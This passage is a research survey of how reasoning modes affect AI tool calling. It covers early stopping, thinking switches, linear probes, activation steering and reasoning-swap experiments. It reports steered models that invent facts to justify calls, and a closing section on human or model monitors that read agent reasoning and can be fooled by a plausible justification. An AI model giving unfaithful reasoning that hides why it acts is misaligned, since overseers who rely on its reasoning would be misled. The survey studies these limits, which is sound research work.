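To estimate how much stopping early could help, Song and colleagues closed the think block after every sentence and had Qwen3-4B-Thinking write its answer each time. When they chose the best stopping point for each non-live BFCL request in hindsight, the error rate fell to 5% and the model needed 89% fewer reasoning tokens. ThinkBrake reduced tokens by only 12% to 33% in the same categories.

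Some of this potential gain is luck. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of getting a request right wherever it stops reasoning. If it stops at 20 different points and the answers are independent, at least one will be right 88% of the time. Choosing that point afterwards makes the model look capable of a task it usually fails. The real effect is probably smaller, because successive answers from the same reasoning are not independent. Still, no stopping rule could recover the part of the gain that comes from luck.

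In *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) reduced the problem by generating 16 answers at each stopping point. They tested six reasoning models on mathematics, science and programming, and compared the best results that different strategies could achieve in hindsight. Full reasoning scored about 72%. Choosing the best token limit for each question raised this to 76%, and choosing the best stopping point for each attempt raised it to 81%. An adapted version of ThinkBrake fell short of the best possible accuracy for the tokens it used. The results support deciding when to stop during the reasoning instead of setting a limit in advance, but the study included no tool calls.

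Closing the think block also doesn't guarantee that the model stops reasoning. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*, compared ten stopping methods, not including ThinkBrake, on five models. No method was consistently best, and the models showed signs of still reasoning in their answers after a forced stop. They did not test tool calls either, where continued reasoning could be a bigger problem. An extra "wait, let me check" may do no harm in a written answer, but a strict parser that expects a tool call may reject the whole output. ThinkBrake also needs access to the model's token probabilities and think tags, which many commercial APIs do not provide.

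## Thinking modes switched on, switched off or left to the model

A thinking mode sets in advance whether a model reasons at all, whereas a token budget cuts off reasoning that has already begun. Comparing the same model with the mode on and off also holds its training constant.

In these tests, thinking helped most on long tasks where each step depends on the previous result. It helped a little on simple single calls. It made three Qwen models worse at searching a huge library for the right tools.

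### One call, or one choice of tools

On BFCL requests with a few available functions, the Qwen3 models that Song and colleagues tested gained only a few points from reasoning. One might expect thinking to matter more with thousands of tools. Dai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *ToolSearcher*, tested this on StableToolBench, which has a library of about 16,000 tools. The model can't read every description, so it writes a search query, reads the five descriptions that come back, and can search again, for up to eight turns. It then lists the tools it would use, without calling them. Recall is the share of the needed tools that it lists, precision is the share of its listed tools that are needed, and F1 combines the two. With thinking off and then on, three models scored:

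| Model | Recall | Precision | F1 | Exactly the right set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.492 → 0.400 | 0.430 → 0.408 | 0.443 → 0.392 | 18.2% → 16.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.475 → 0.400 | 0.410 → 0.411 | 0.423 → 0.388 | 17.8% → 15.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.490 → 0.275 | 0.466 → 0.280 | 0.461 → 0.268 | 24.7% → 12.6% |

With thinking on, the two Qwen3 models mainly lost recall. They missed more of the tools they needed, but the tools they listed were about as likely to be right as with thinking off. Dai and colleagues suggest that the extra reasoning can lead a model to interpret a request too broadly or steer its search away from the required function. These models may also have stopped searching sooner.

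Qwen3.6-27B's scores all fell by 40% to 49%. Scores would fall by roughly that much if two in five replies contained no usable list, so the figures can't show whether thinking made the model choose worse tools or just produce more broken replies.

These models had no special training for the task, but Dai and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train two smaller models to search the library, with and without a written reasoning step before each search. The reasoning step lowered Qwen2.5-7B's F1 from 0.513 to 0.462. It slightly raised the score, from 0.294 to 0.302, on one of the hardest groups of requests, which need several related tools. The reward did not depend on the quality of the reasoning, and the researchers observed that the model often just paraphrased the request.

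For Qwen3-4B, the paper reports that the reasoning step lowered F1 from 0.531 to 0.496 but raised the share of exactly right sets from 31.6% to 33.1%. However, all four overall figures for this version match those the paper gives elsewhere for a different method, plain retrieval from a library of 4,000 tools. One of the two rows is probably a copying error, so the apparent benefit should be ignored until someone checks the figures.

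### Long tasks with rules to follow

*CCTU* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine leading models of early 2026 on 200 tasks that combine tool use with explicit rules. In one task, the model has at most 20 rounds, can use a certain tool only once, must call it before another tool, and must end its answer with a period. Software checks every step and returns an error message when the model breaks a rule.

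The solve rate counts tasks that the model completes with every rule satisfied in the end, including rules that it broke and then repaired. The perfect solve rate counts only tasks without any violation. Each figure is an average of three runs, with thinking off and then on:

| Model | Solve rate | Perfect solve rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 20.33% → 24.50% | 16.00% → 18.17% |
| GPT-5.1 | 18.17% → 22.83% | 14.17% → 16.50% |
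| Seed-2.0-Pro | 18.17% → 20.33% | 10.00% → 14.83% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 21.33% → 24.83% | 7.00% → 10.67% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 17.00% → 18.00% | 6.50% → 9.00% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 19.00% → 19.33% | 10.17% → 10.50% |
| OpenAI o3 | 11.50% → 11.83% | 8.00% → 8.17% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.50% → 34.17% | 15.50% → 14.83% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 22.67% → 21.33% | 10.67% → 7.67% |

Seven of the nine models improved on both measures, though Gemini 3 Pro and o3 barely changed. Their public settings could reduce reasoning but apparently not turn it off, so their "off" condition may have been low reasoning.

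The gains depended heavily on the kind of task. Thinking raised the nine models' average perfect solve rate by 0.3 points on questions that need a single lookup and by 3.1 points on those that need a chain of lookups. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5-Plus each gained about 6.7 points on the chains. When a task combined several chains, the average gain was only 1.1 points, possibly because most models almost always failed these tasks anyway.

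The prompts in both modes also include an instruction to write out a plan before acting. Turning thinking on therefore adds built-in reasoning to a model that should already be writing some, so the results may understate how much reasoning of any kind helps.

Ye and colleagues attribute the results for Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 to overthinking. Claude's result hardly needs explaining, because its perfect solve rate fell by four attempts out of 600, which is less than the normal variation between its runs. Kimi's fell by 18 attempts, which is better evidence of a real decline.

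Their example from Claude shows how thinking can go wrong. The European Parliament approved a ban on selling one type of vehicle from 2035, and the user asks which type. The search tool has separate fields for the type of action, the subject, the vehicle type and so on. In both modes, Claude's first search leaves out the vehicle type and finds nothing. With thinking off, Claude then adds only "combustion engine" and gets the answer. With thinking on, it adds "combustion engine" but also changes the subject from "vehicle sales" to "emissions". It later restores the subject but changes the action from "ban" to "approval". Each search contains at least one new mistake, and Claude never tries the correct combination.

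Changing one thing at a time would have been better here. But the tool is also rather strange, since it returns the answer only if the model has already entered that answer as the vehicle type. With an ordinary search engine, trying a broader subject might have been sensible.

The example from Kimi has a similar problem. Asked where Palestinians and Israeli police clashed on April 5, 2023, the model with thinking off searches for "Israel", then "Palestine", and finds that the clashes were at the Al-Aqsa Mosque. With thinking on, it searches for "Jerusalem", then "the West Bank", and runs out of calls. The mosque is in Jerusalem, so "Jerusalem" was a more precise search than "Israel" or "Palestine", but the simulated tool returned nothing for it. Some apparent overthinking may therefore be the model using outside knowledge that doesn't match the exact words a tool accepts. The failure still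 matters because real software can be just as literal.

Thinking also changed which rules the models broke. With thinking on, GPT-5.1 followed limits on particular tools better but exceeded the limit on total calls more often. Error messages didn't always help. With thinking on, Seed-2.0-Pro got an error message with an instruction to call two tools together. It reasoned that it had already used one of them, called only the other and got the same error.

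### Thinking in the planner and in its helpers

An agent can also consist of several models, each with its own switch. Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, built such a system from Qwen3-8B. One copy, the orchestrator, plans the work and delegates tasks to three helpers, which search the web, write and run code, and read files. They turned thinking on and off separately for the orchestrator and the helpers:

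| Thinking on for | GAIA | MuSiQue | GPQA | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 12.7% | 11.0% | 42.4% | 20.0% |
| Helpers only | 15.8% | 14.0% | 41.9% | 25.0% |
| Orchestrator only | 23.0% | 14.0% | 58.6% | 55.0% |
| Everyone | 24.8% | 15.0% | 58.6% | 55.0% |

GAIA tests general assistants, MuSiQue has questions that require facts from several documents, GPQA covers graduate-level science, and AIME is competition mathematics. Thinking in the orchestrator accounts for most of the improvement on three of these four benchmarks. It adds 0.6 seconds per question, compared with 6.1 seconds for thinking in the helpers. The increase is small because an orchestrator that thinks first makes fewer calls, 1.1 per question instead of 2.7, which saves nearly as much time as the thinking takes.

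The largest gains, however, have little to do with tools. With thinking on, the orchestrator made no tool calls on AIME, its calls on GPQA fell from 72 to 5, and it solved more of the problems itself. Correct answers rose from 21 to 38 out of 165 on GAIA, which is a better test of tool use, but by only six out of 200 on MuSiQue.

In one of the study's GAIA examples, the user asks about a line of dialogue in an online video. With thinking off, the orchestrator calls a video analysis tool that doesn't exist, gets nothing back, and repeats the call until it has used all 15 turns. With thinking on, it notices that it has no such tool, searches the web once and finds the line. In Yin and colleagues' tests, thinking made the same model hallucinate tools more often, but no tool could serve the request in those tests. In the GAIA example, a web search could answer the question, and thinking helped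 the model find that option.

Żywot and colleagues also describe three ways in which thinking made the orchestrator fail:

- It skipped a tool it needed. The orchestrator worked through a calculation in its reasoning and confidently gave a wrong answer. With thinking off, it had used the code helper and got the answer right.
- It corrupted a search query. The orchestrator already had a strong belief about part of the question, so it searched for confirmation of that belief. With thinking off, it had searched for the answer directly and found it in one call.
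- It gave up before searching. The orchestrator reasoned that an old version of an online document must be inaccessible, and returned a disclaimer instead of the one-word answer, without trying to find the document.

In all three failures, the model relied on its reasoning instead of evidence that it could have obtained with one call. The first failure was an attempt to solve the problem without tools, the same behavior that usually worked on AIME. Żywot and colleagues do not count how often each failure occurred. On GAIA, the failures were clearly less common than the improvements, but a developer whose agent must always check a database might care more about the failures.

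### Keeping earlier reasoning between calls

On a long task, a model may reason before every call. The developer then has to decide whether the model should still see its earlier reasoning at later steps. Write $r_k$ for the reasoning before call $c_k$, and $o_k$ for the tool's output. If the software keeps all the reasoning, the model writes its third call with probability

$$P(c_3 \mid x, r_1, c_1, o_1, r_2, c_2, o_2, r_3).$$

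If the software discards old reasoning, the model no longer conditions on $r_1$ and $r_2$. The context still contains the tool calls and their results, but not the reasons for those calls, the options already ruled out or the plan for the next steps. The model has to work these out again in $r_3$ or do without them.

Software often discards the reasoning by accident. MiniMax (2025), the Chinese company that develops the M2 model, reported that many users of M2 were losing it between turns. The most widely used interface, OpenAI's Chat Completions format, had no way to send earlier reasoning back to the model. Anthropic's interface did, but many applications left the reasoning out anyway. MiniMax added a separate field for it to its own version of the OpenAI format, and published M2's scores with and without the earlier reasoning:

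| Benchmark | Reasoning kept | Reasoning discarded | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 87 | 64 | +23 |
| BrowseComp | 44.0 | 31.4 | +12.6 |
| GAIA | 75.7 | 67.9 | +7.8 |
| xBench | 72.0 | 66.0 | +6.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 69.4 | 67.2 | +2.2 |

The 23-point difference on τ²-bench, the customer service benchmark, is larger than any that Ye and colleagues found from turning thinking on. The difference is smallest on SWE-bench Verified, where the model fixes bugs in real software, possibly because much of the progress on a bug is visible in the edited files and test results, whereas a plan for handling a customer's three requests may exist only in the reasoning.

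MiniMax published these figures to persuade developers to use its model in a particular way, and its announcement doesn't give the number of runs. MiniMax also says M2 works best when developers pass its earlier reasoning back to it. If M2 always had that reasoning during training, it hasn't learned to work without it. A model that had learned to do so might lose much less performance when the reasoning is removed. Whatever the cause, the advice to keep the reasoning is still sound for M2 users.

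Reasoning between tool calls increases token use and response time, according to *Interleaved Thinking*, a documentation page for vLLM, which is software that runs open models. If the software also keeps that reasoning, the model has to process it again at every later step. With 300 tokens of reasoning before each of 20 calls, the later steps process a total of 57,000 tokens of old reasoning, although software that stores intermediate computations can avoid much of the repeated work.

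As a compromise, Żywot and colleagues' system gives the orchestrator its initial analysis of the question and a short summary of each step instead of the full history. The system used 9,100 to 11,700 tokens per question across all thinking modes, while a single 8-billion-parameter model with the full history and thinking on used 19,500.

The evidence that this record improves accuracy is mixed. With thinking on for the orchestrator, removing the record lowered accuracy from 55.0% to 36.7% on AIME and from 58.6% to 50.5% on GPQA. On the two benchmarks that depend most on searching, removing it led to only two fewer correct answers on GAIA and raised accuracy from 14.0% to 18.0% on MuSiQue.

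### Training a model to think only on some calls

A thinking mode set once applies to every call in a conversation, though a greeting needs less thought than a disputed refund. In *Ada-RS*, a PayPal study, Ge, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to decide before each reply whether to think. The model always opens a think block but can leave it empty.

The training data were synthetic conversations with an online shop. At each point in a conversation, a teacher model writes six replies, three with thinking on and three with it off. Reply $i$ earns

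$$r_i = c_i - \alpha\, s\, |t_i|.$$

Here $c_i$ is 1 if the reply solves the task, for instance with the correct tool call, and 0 otherwise. $|t_i|$ is the number of sentences in the think block, $s$ is the share of the six replies that are correct, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty for thinking is therefore larger on requests that the model usually gets right.

The method then forms pairs of replies and keeps each pair with probability

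$$p_{ij} = \exp\!\left(\frac{\Delta_{ij} - \Delta_{\max}}{\beta}\right),$$

where $\Delta_{ij}$ is the gap between the two rewards and $\Delta_{\max}$ is the largest gap among the six replies. (The paper prints the gap with its sign, which would make the result depend on the order of the replies, so presumably its size is meant.) A small $\beta$ keeps only pairs with nearly the largest gap. The kept pairs become the training data for DPO.

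Suppose $\alpha = 0.01$, $\beta = 0.1$ and every non-empty think block has ten sentences. On a hard request, the three replies with thinking are right and the three without it are wrong. Then $s$ is 0.5, and the right replies get a reward of 0.95 while the wrong ones get 0. The nine pairs that match a thinking reply with a non-thinking one all have the largest reward gap, so the method keeps them all, and the model learns to think. The method almost never keeps the other six pairs.

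On an easy request, all six replies are right, so $s$ is 1. The replies with thinking earn 0.90 and the others earn 1. The gap of 0.10 is still the largest among the six, so the method again keeps all nine mixed pairs, but now the reply without thinking wins each one. Comparing every gap with the largest one lets a small length penalty matter on easy requests without competing with correctness on hard ones.

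A second version of the method uses DAPO, a relative of GRPO. It samples eight replies from the model that it is training, always keeps those with above-average rewards, and randomly discards most of the rest. The test set had 2,510 tool calls, and accuracy required both the right tool and the right arguments:

| Training | Accuracy | Calls with thinking | Output tokens | Of which reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
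| Ada-RS with DPO, $\beta = 1$ | 84.10% | 50.60% | 236.5 | 126.5 |
| Ada-RS with DPO, $\beta = 0.1$ | 89.24% | 6.10% | 87.8 | 0.9 |
| Ada-RS with DPO, $\beta \approx 0$ | 90.04% | 13.03% | 87.2 | 0.9 |
| Ada-RS with DAPO, $\beta = 0.1$ | 87.97% | 4.22% | 81.7 | 37.7 |

Compared with the original model with thinking on, Ada-RS cut output tokens by up to about 80% and the thinking rate by up to about 95%. SFT on a mixture of examples, three quarters of them with reasoning, gave the highest accuracy in the main comparison. However, that model used thinking on about half of the calls and produced the longest replies. Ordinary preference training with DPO left the model thinking on every call.

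Besides the sampling rule, Ge and colleagues added a term to the DPO loss that directly makes the preferred reply more likely. Without this term, accuracy fell to 63.82% and the model thought on every call, even with the same reward and sampling rule. They credit the term with making the model selective about when to think, and the sampling with strengthening the effect. Stricter sampling seems to help, since lowering $\beta$ from 1 to 0.1 raised accuracy by 5 points and cut the output by almost two thirds.

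The token counts also raise doubts about how selective the DPO version is. It thought on 6.1% of calls and averaged 0.94 reasoning tokens per reply. That is about 15 tokens each time it thought, roughly one short sentence, so the model had more or less learned not to reason. The DAPO version thought even less often but wrote almost 900 tokens when it did, which is much closer to what the method is supposed to teach.

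The original model with thinking turned off was substantially less accurate, so the training helped. But Ge and colleagues do not compare Ada-RS with a model trained on correct calls with the think block always empty. If that model also reached 89%, handling the shop's requests would depend more on practice with its tools than on reasoning, and the model would have little need to decide whether to think.

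Accuracy per call also obscures the effect of rare mistakes. The test conversations average about seven tool calls, so at 89% accuracy per call, more than half would contain a mistake if errors were independent. Thinking that helps on a few hard calls could therefore matter a great deal to the customer, even if it barely changes average accuracy.

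## Whether the model knows before it reasons that a tool is needed

Reasoning can help a model decide whether to call a tool only if the decision is still open when the reasoning starts. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* that a model's activations show whether it needs a tool before it writes anything, and that reasoning adds little. Their evidence for the first claim is fairly good, but their case against reasoning is much weaker. In another experiment, replacing an agent's reasoning changed what it did next.

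### Needed and needless calls

Sun and colleagues built a benchmark called When2Tool, with 18 simulated environments. The model always has a suitable tool, so the question is whether it needs to use it. Six environments cover each of three kinds of need:

- **Calculation.** The model knows the operation, but the numbers may be too large. An easy task is 20 + 20, and a hard one multiplies an 11-digit number by a 12-digit one.
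- **Knowledge.** An easy task asks for the capital of France. A hard one asks for the year of the Accord of Velmorath, an invented event that exists only in the tool's database.
- **Execution.** The model knows the rules but may slip while following them. An easy task asks what `print(len('hello'))` prints, and a hard one asks for the result of a loop that runs 111 times.

In each group, one of the six environments chains three steps, each depending on the previous result. All the environments have easy, medium and hard tasks. The team tested four Qwen3 models, with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion. Without tools, the six models solved on average 69.4% of the easy tasks, 54.4% of the medium ones and 15.5% of the hard ones. The difficulty levels are only a rough guide to whether a particular model needs a tool, since the smallest Qwen model solved 37.0%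 of the easy tasks without one.

When tools were available and the prompt had no advice about using them, the models called them far too often. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks.

### Reasoning about the need before acting

Sun and colleagues then tried reason-then-act prompting, in which the model must first reason about whether it can solve the task directly or needs a tool, and then act on its own assessment. On the 2,250 test tasks without chains, five of the models scored:

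| Model | Accuracy, ordinary prompt | Accuracy, reason-then-act | Calls, ordinary prompt | Calls, reason-then-act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 88.2% | 84.7% | 2,709 | 1,923 |
| Qwen3-4B | 89.2% | 83.4% | 2,118 | 1,024 |
| Qwen3-14B | 93.7% | 92.0% | 2,211 | 1,589 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.5% | 31.2% | 3,708 | 2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83.1% | 47.9% | 4,377 | 0 |

The Llama models described the tool call they would make but almost never made it. Both scored lower than they had without tools (42.7% and 53.0%, on a test set that also includes the chained tasks). Their failure to produce the call is little evidence of whether they can judge when they need one.

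Reasoning removed many needless calls by the Qwen models, but it also removed some necessary ones. The trade-off is clearest when the prompt also describes tools as expensive. With that prompt, Qwen3-14B made 67 fewer calls per 100 easy tasks than with the ordinary prompt, and its accuracy on them fell by 4.4 points. On hard tasks it made only 28 fewer calls per 100, but its accuracy fell by 9.7 points. It lost one correct answer for about every 15 calls saved on easy tasks, and one for about every three on hard tasks.

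Yet the same warning about expense worked better when the model also reasoned first. With the warning alone, Qwen3-14B made 1,020 calls and scored 77.3%. With reasoning added, it made 1,034 calls and scored 85.5%. The reasoning helped the model either use its calls on the right tasks or solve more tasks without a tool. On the chained tasks, reasoning first raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy from 21.2% to 55.7%, while its calls fell from 1,180 to 345.

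### Reading the need from the activations

Sun and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, to test whether the model has information about the need for a tool before it replies. They first had each model attempt every training task without tools, then labeled the tasks it failed as needing a tool ($y=1$) and the tasks it solved as not needing one ($y=0$). The labels therefore differ from model to model.

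They then ran the model once over the prompt and recorded its activations at the last token, in every layer. For Qwen3-4B this gives a list $\mathbf{x}$ of 94,720 numbers. The probe assigns a weight to each number and converts the weighted sum into a probability:

$$p = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{x} + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The probe can only compute a weighted sum of the activations, so it can't solve the task itself. If it predicts well, the relevant information must already be in the activations in a simple form.

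The team trained each probe on 900 tasks and measured its AUROC on the 2,250 test tasks. AUROC is the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen task that needs a tool than to a randomly chosen one that does not, so guessing would give 0.5. The six probes had AUROCs between 0.89 and 0.96. The Llama probes reached 0.93 and 0.94, although these models had failed to make calls when told to reason first.

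Some of this success must come from recognizing hard tasks. A classifier given only the difficulty level would have an AUROC of about 0.78, as calculated from Qwen3-14B's accuracy without tools at each level. The probe does much better, with an AUROC of 0.957 overall and above 0.90 within each level. But the kind of task varies within a level, and the prompt's wording can reveal it. For example, a hash function called `MURMUR_CUSTOM` is an obvious sign that the model will need a tool. The paper doesn't compare the probe with a classifier trained only on the prompt's words, which would show how much such signs contribute. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not establish that the probe is independent of surface cues.

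Their test on unfamiliar environments is also rather lenient. They trained a probe on three of the five single-step environments in each group but evaluated it on all five, so most of the test environments were familiar. When they applied Qwen3-4B's probe to six sets of open-domain questions without retraining it, its AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.80. These scores are still clearly better than guessing and probably closer to what a developer would see in a new application.

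### Turning the probe's verdict into a prefill

Sun and colleagues used the probe to choose the first sentence of the model's reply. If $p$ is below a threshold $\tau$, the software writes, "I can solve this directly without using a tool." Otherwise it writes, "I need to use a tool for this question." The model can still ignore the suggestion.

In practice, the software halves the weighted sum before converting it to a probability, which makes the scores less extreme. If the sum is −1, then $p = \sigma(-0.5) \approx 0.38$. The model then gets the sentence about solving the task directly if the threshold is 0.5, and the one about using a tool if it is 0.3. A higher threshold means fewer calls. One passage in the paper reverses this relationship, but the results follow it. The probe adds less than a millisecond because the model computes these activations anyway.

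With a threshold of 0.5, the method cut calls by an average of 38% and accuracy by 1.7 points. The averages conceal large differences between the models:

| Model | Change in calls | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | −21% | +0.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | −38% | −0.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | −45% | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | −52% | −4.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −36% | −9.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −34% | +5.2 |

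The probe had little to do with Llama-3.3-70B's improvement. At every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, the model's accuracy stayed between 88.3% and 89.2% and it made between 2,804 and 2,976 calls, so it hardly mattered which sentence the software chose. Starting the reply with either sentence seems to have helped. The four Qwen models are better evidence for the method, and their averages are similar, with 39% fewer calls and accuracy 1.5 points lower.

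Because the probe does better, Sun and colleagues conclude that reasoning about the need for a tool is "largely superficial". For Qwen3-4B the difference is small. At about 1,025 calls, the model scored 84.8% with the probe and 83.4% with reason-then-act prompting. The probe was also trained on 900 labeled tasks from the same benchmark, while the reasoning prompt used none.

A fairer comparison uses signals that need no training, such as the probability that the model begins its reply with a tool call, which measures its immediate inclination to use one. When this signal determined the prefilled sentence, Qwen3-4B scored 78.4% and made 0.449 calls per task. With reasoning instead, it scored 83.4% and made 0.455 calls per task. Some of the five-point gain may come from reasoning helping the model solve more tasks without tools, but reasoning clearly did better than this signal.

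A model can also make fewer tool calls for reasons unrelated to whether it needs the tool. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require two facts, the probe cut Qwen3-4B's searches from 802 to 404 and raised its accuracy from 26.0% to 28.8%, or seven more correct answers out of 250. But telling the model that tool use was mandatory cut the searches to 367 and left accuracy at 26.0%.

### What a successful probe leaves open

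It is easy to go from "a probe can predict the need for a tool" to "the model has already decided, so its reasoning is just for show". There are really three separate claims here:

- **The need is decodable.** A classifier can predict from the activations whether the model would fail without a tool.
- **The choice is already made.** The model will call a tool, or not, whatever it goes on to write.
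- **The reasoning has no effect.** Deleting or replacing it would leave the action unchanged.

The When2Tool probe supports only the claim that the need for a tool is decodable. Its labels record whether the model can solve a task without a tool, not whether it calls one. The models often called tools on tasks they could solve without them, so the decodable need does not settle the choice. Anyone who reads a question about today's weather can also predict that a model will need a tool, without knowing what the model has decided.

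*Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) separates the need for a tool from the action of calling one. It describes a probe for the action and steers the model by adding a chosen direction to its activations while it runs. Steering along the action direction corrected some needless calls and some missing ones in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B.

Even a choice made in advance would not make the reasoning useless, since the model might still need to work out the arguments.

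### Decoding and steering the choice

In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) tested the claim about the choice more directly. They trained probes to predict whether a model would actually call a tool from its activations just before the first reasoning token. They studied Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B on When2Call and on BFCL requests with either one suitable tool or none. The AUROC was above 0.90 for all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 for three.

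The predictions became less accurate early in the reasoning but were nearly perfect by the end. The early prediction agreed with the final one more than 80% of the time, so the reasoning may still change the decision in a minority of cases. Surface cues are a problem here too, because it is often clear from the prompt alone that no tool fits.

The researchers then intervened. They averaged the activations before reasoning for requests where the model called a tool ($\mu_+$) and for requests where it did not ($\mu_-$), and added a multiple of the difference to the model's activations $\mathbf{h}$:

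$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha(\mu_+ - \mu_-).$$

A positive $\alpha$ pushes the model toward a call and a negative one pushes it away. At the strongest settings, steering changed the decision in this share of 100 requests per test:

| Model | When2Call, call removed | When2Call, call added | BFCL, call removed | BFCL, call added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, thinking on | 49% | 62% | 26% | 53% |
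| Qwen3-4B, thinking off | 18% | 29% | 20% | 27% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, thinking on | 11% | 21% | 58% | 79% |

Adding a direction from an unrelated true-or-false task changed no decisions, so the effect is specific to tool calls.

When steering changed the model's decision, the reasoning often justified the new one. In one example, a user asks Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark", but the only tool sets the volume. Without steering, the model explains that it cannot play music. With steering, it notes the same limitation, speculates about what the user wants, and concludes that it should set the volume to 100. Two language models classified such changes. They agreed on 58 of the calls that steering added for Qwen3-4B on When2Call, and found that the reasoning in 53 of these had invented facts, default values or user intentions, perhaps because a call that makes no sense is hard to justify otherwise.

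This experiment does not show that the choice was fixed before the reasoning. Esakkiraja and colleagues computed the direction from activations before the reasoning, but they applied it while the model read the prompt and throughout its reply. Steering could therefore have shaped the reasoning, which then led to the call. Steering worked less well on Qwen3-4B with thinking off, which also fits this explanation. There would be no obvious reason for that result if the reasoning had no effect on the decision. Researchers could test the alternatives by turning steering off at the opening think tag, or by giving the steered reasoning to an unsteered copy of the model.

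Other studies confirm that activations control tool calls, but they don't establish when the choice forms. *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering* (2026) reports that steering moved the call rate in five models from near 0 to near 1. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) describes using steering to switch which tool a model picks. The steering had an effect well before the last layer, so it did more than make the new tool's name a more likely next word.

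Some decisions seem to form late. In *Why2Speak* (2026), which concerns models that can act or abstain, probes had an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.68 over the first three quarters of the reasoning, little better than the 0.631 of a classifier that saw only the text. At the end of the reasoning, they reached 0.976. A probe at that point may only be detecting a conclusion the model has already written, but the low scores before it are hard to reconcile with an early decision. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), a probe on the prompt predicted the answers to logic puzzles no better than chance.

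### Replacing the reasoning

The most direct way to test whether reasoning affects a model's action is to change only the reasoning. Neither the replaced traces in the Arabic shared task nor R2IF's effectiveness score provides such a test.

Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, ran this test on an agent that manages files. The agent must archive every unlocked log file and never touch a locked one. Occasionally it learns from a message that a file's lock has changed, but not whether the file is now locked or unlocked. It has to work that out from the history, which always stays in its context.

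Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B broke the rule in 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete a file. With reasoning, it did so in 1.4% to 2.3%, depending on how much of its earlier reasoning the software kept. For Qwen3.5-9B, the rate fell from 15.2% to between 3.4% and 4.8%.

Mouseli and Moayedi then gave Qwen3-8B different text before its command at 400 saved points. They included a filler condition of the kind that the Arabic reasoning model's evaluation lacked:

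| Text before the command | Attempts that broke the rule |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| Dots, as many as the reasoning had tokens | 47% |
| Reasoning about a different history | 82% |
| A correct table of every file's lock and location | 32% |
| The model's own reasoning | 6% |

Extra tokens alone had no effect. Even the correct table helped much less than reasoning, apparently because the model also had to connect each lock to what it was allowed to do. These percentages come from few attempts (3 violations in 52 with the model's own reasoning), but the advantage of that reasoning is large.

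The researchers made 114 pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked, then swapped Qwen3-8B's reasoning between the two histories in each pair. The model never moved the locked file when it had the reasoning it wrote for the locked version, but it did so in 43 pairs when given the reasoning it wrote for the unlocked version. Changing the history but not the reasoning altered the decision to move the file in at most two pairs. The model mostly followed the reasoning, even when the history contradicted it.

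The effect is not universal. When the history's last record of the lock was out of date, swapped reasoning still redirected Qwen3-8B, which moved the locked file in 39 of 122 pairs instead of 4. Qwen3.5-9B barely changed, moving the locked file in 12 of 303 pairs instead of 7.

Editing only the statements about the lock in the model's finished reasoning changed its move in just one pair. The action therefore seems to depend much more on the plan the reasoning reaches than on the individual facts in it. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) reports a similar pattern, in which agents carried out the decisions they stated but failed to draw the right conclusions from their reasoning.

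These results are compatible with those from When2Tool. A model can probably recognize almost at once that the Accord of Velmorath is unfamiliar, but it has to work through a series of changes to determine whether a file is locked. Reasoning should matter more for the second kind of decision, which is consistent with the gains from thinking on chains of lookups.

### What a person who checks the reasoning can rely on

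Many developers have a person or another model read an agent's reasoning and block dangerous actions. The swap experiment partly supports this practice, because if the action follows the plan in the reasoning, the reader can learn what the agent will do before it acts. Even a poor justification can be useful. For example, a reader can tell from the "Baby Shark" reasoning that the model is about to use a volume control to play a song.

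The reasoning is a much less reliable guide to why the agent acts. A reader couldn't tell from that text that researchers were steering the model. The problem is worse when the justification sounds sensible. In another of Esakkiraja and colleagues' examples, a user asks for a unisex hair salon in Pleasanton, and Qwen3-4B calls the right tool when it isn't steered. When the researchers steer it against the call, it reasons about whether the tool also needs a state, then asks the user for more details. A reader would probably mistake this for caution.

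Esakkiraja and colleagues suggest penalizing models during training when a probe can confidently predict, before the reasoning begins, whether they will call a tool. This might lead models to make some of these decisions during the written reasoning. But when the choice is easy, an early prediction isn't evidence that the reasoning is dishonest, and the penalty might make the decision harder for the probe to detect without making the reasoning more faithful.

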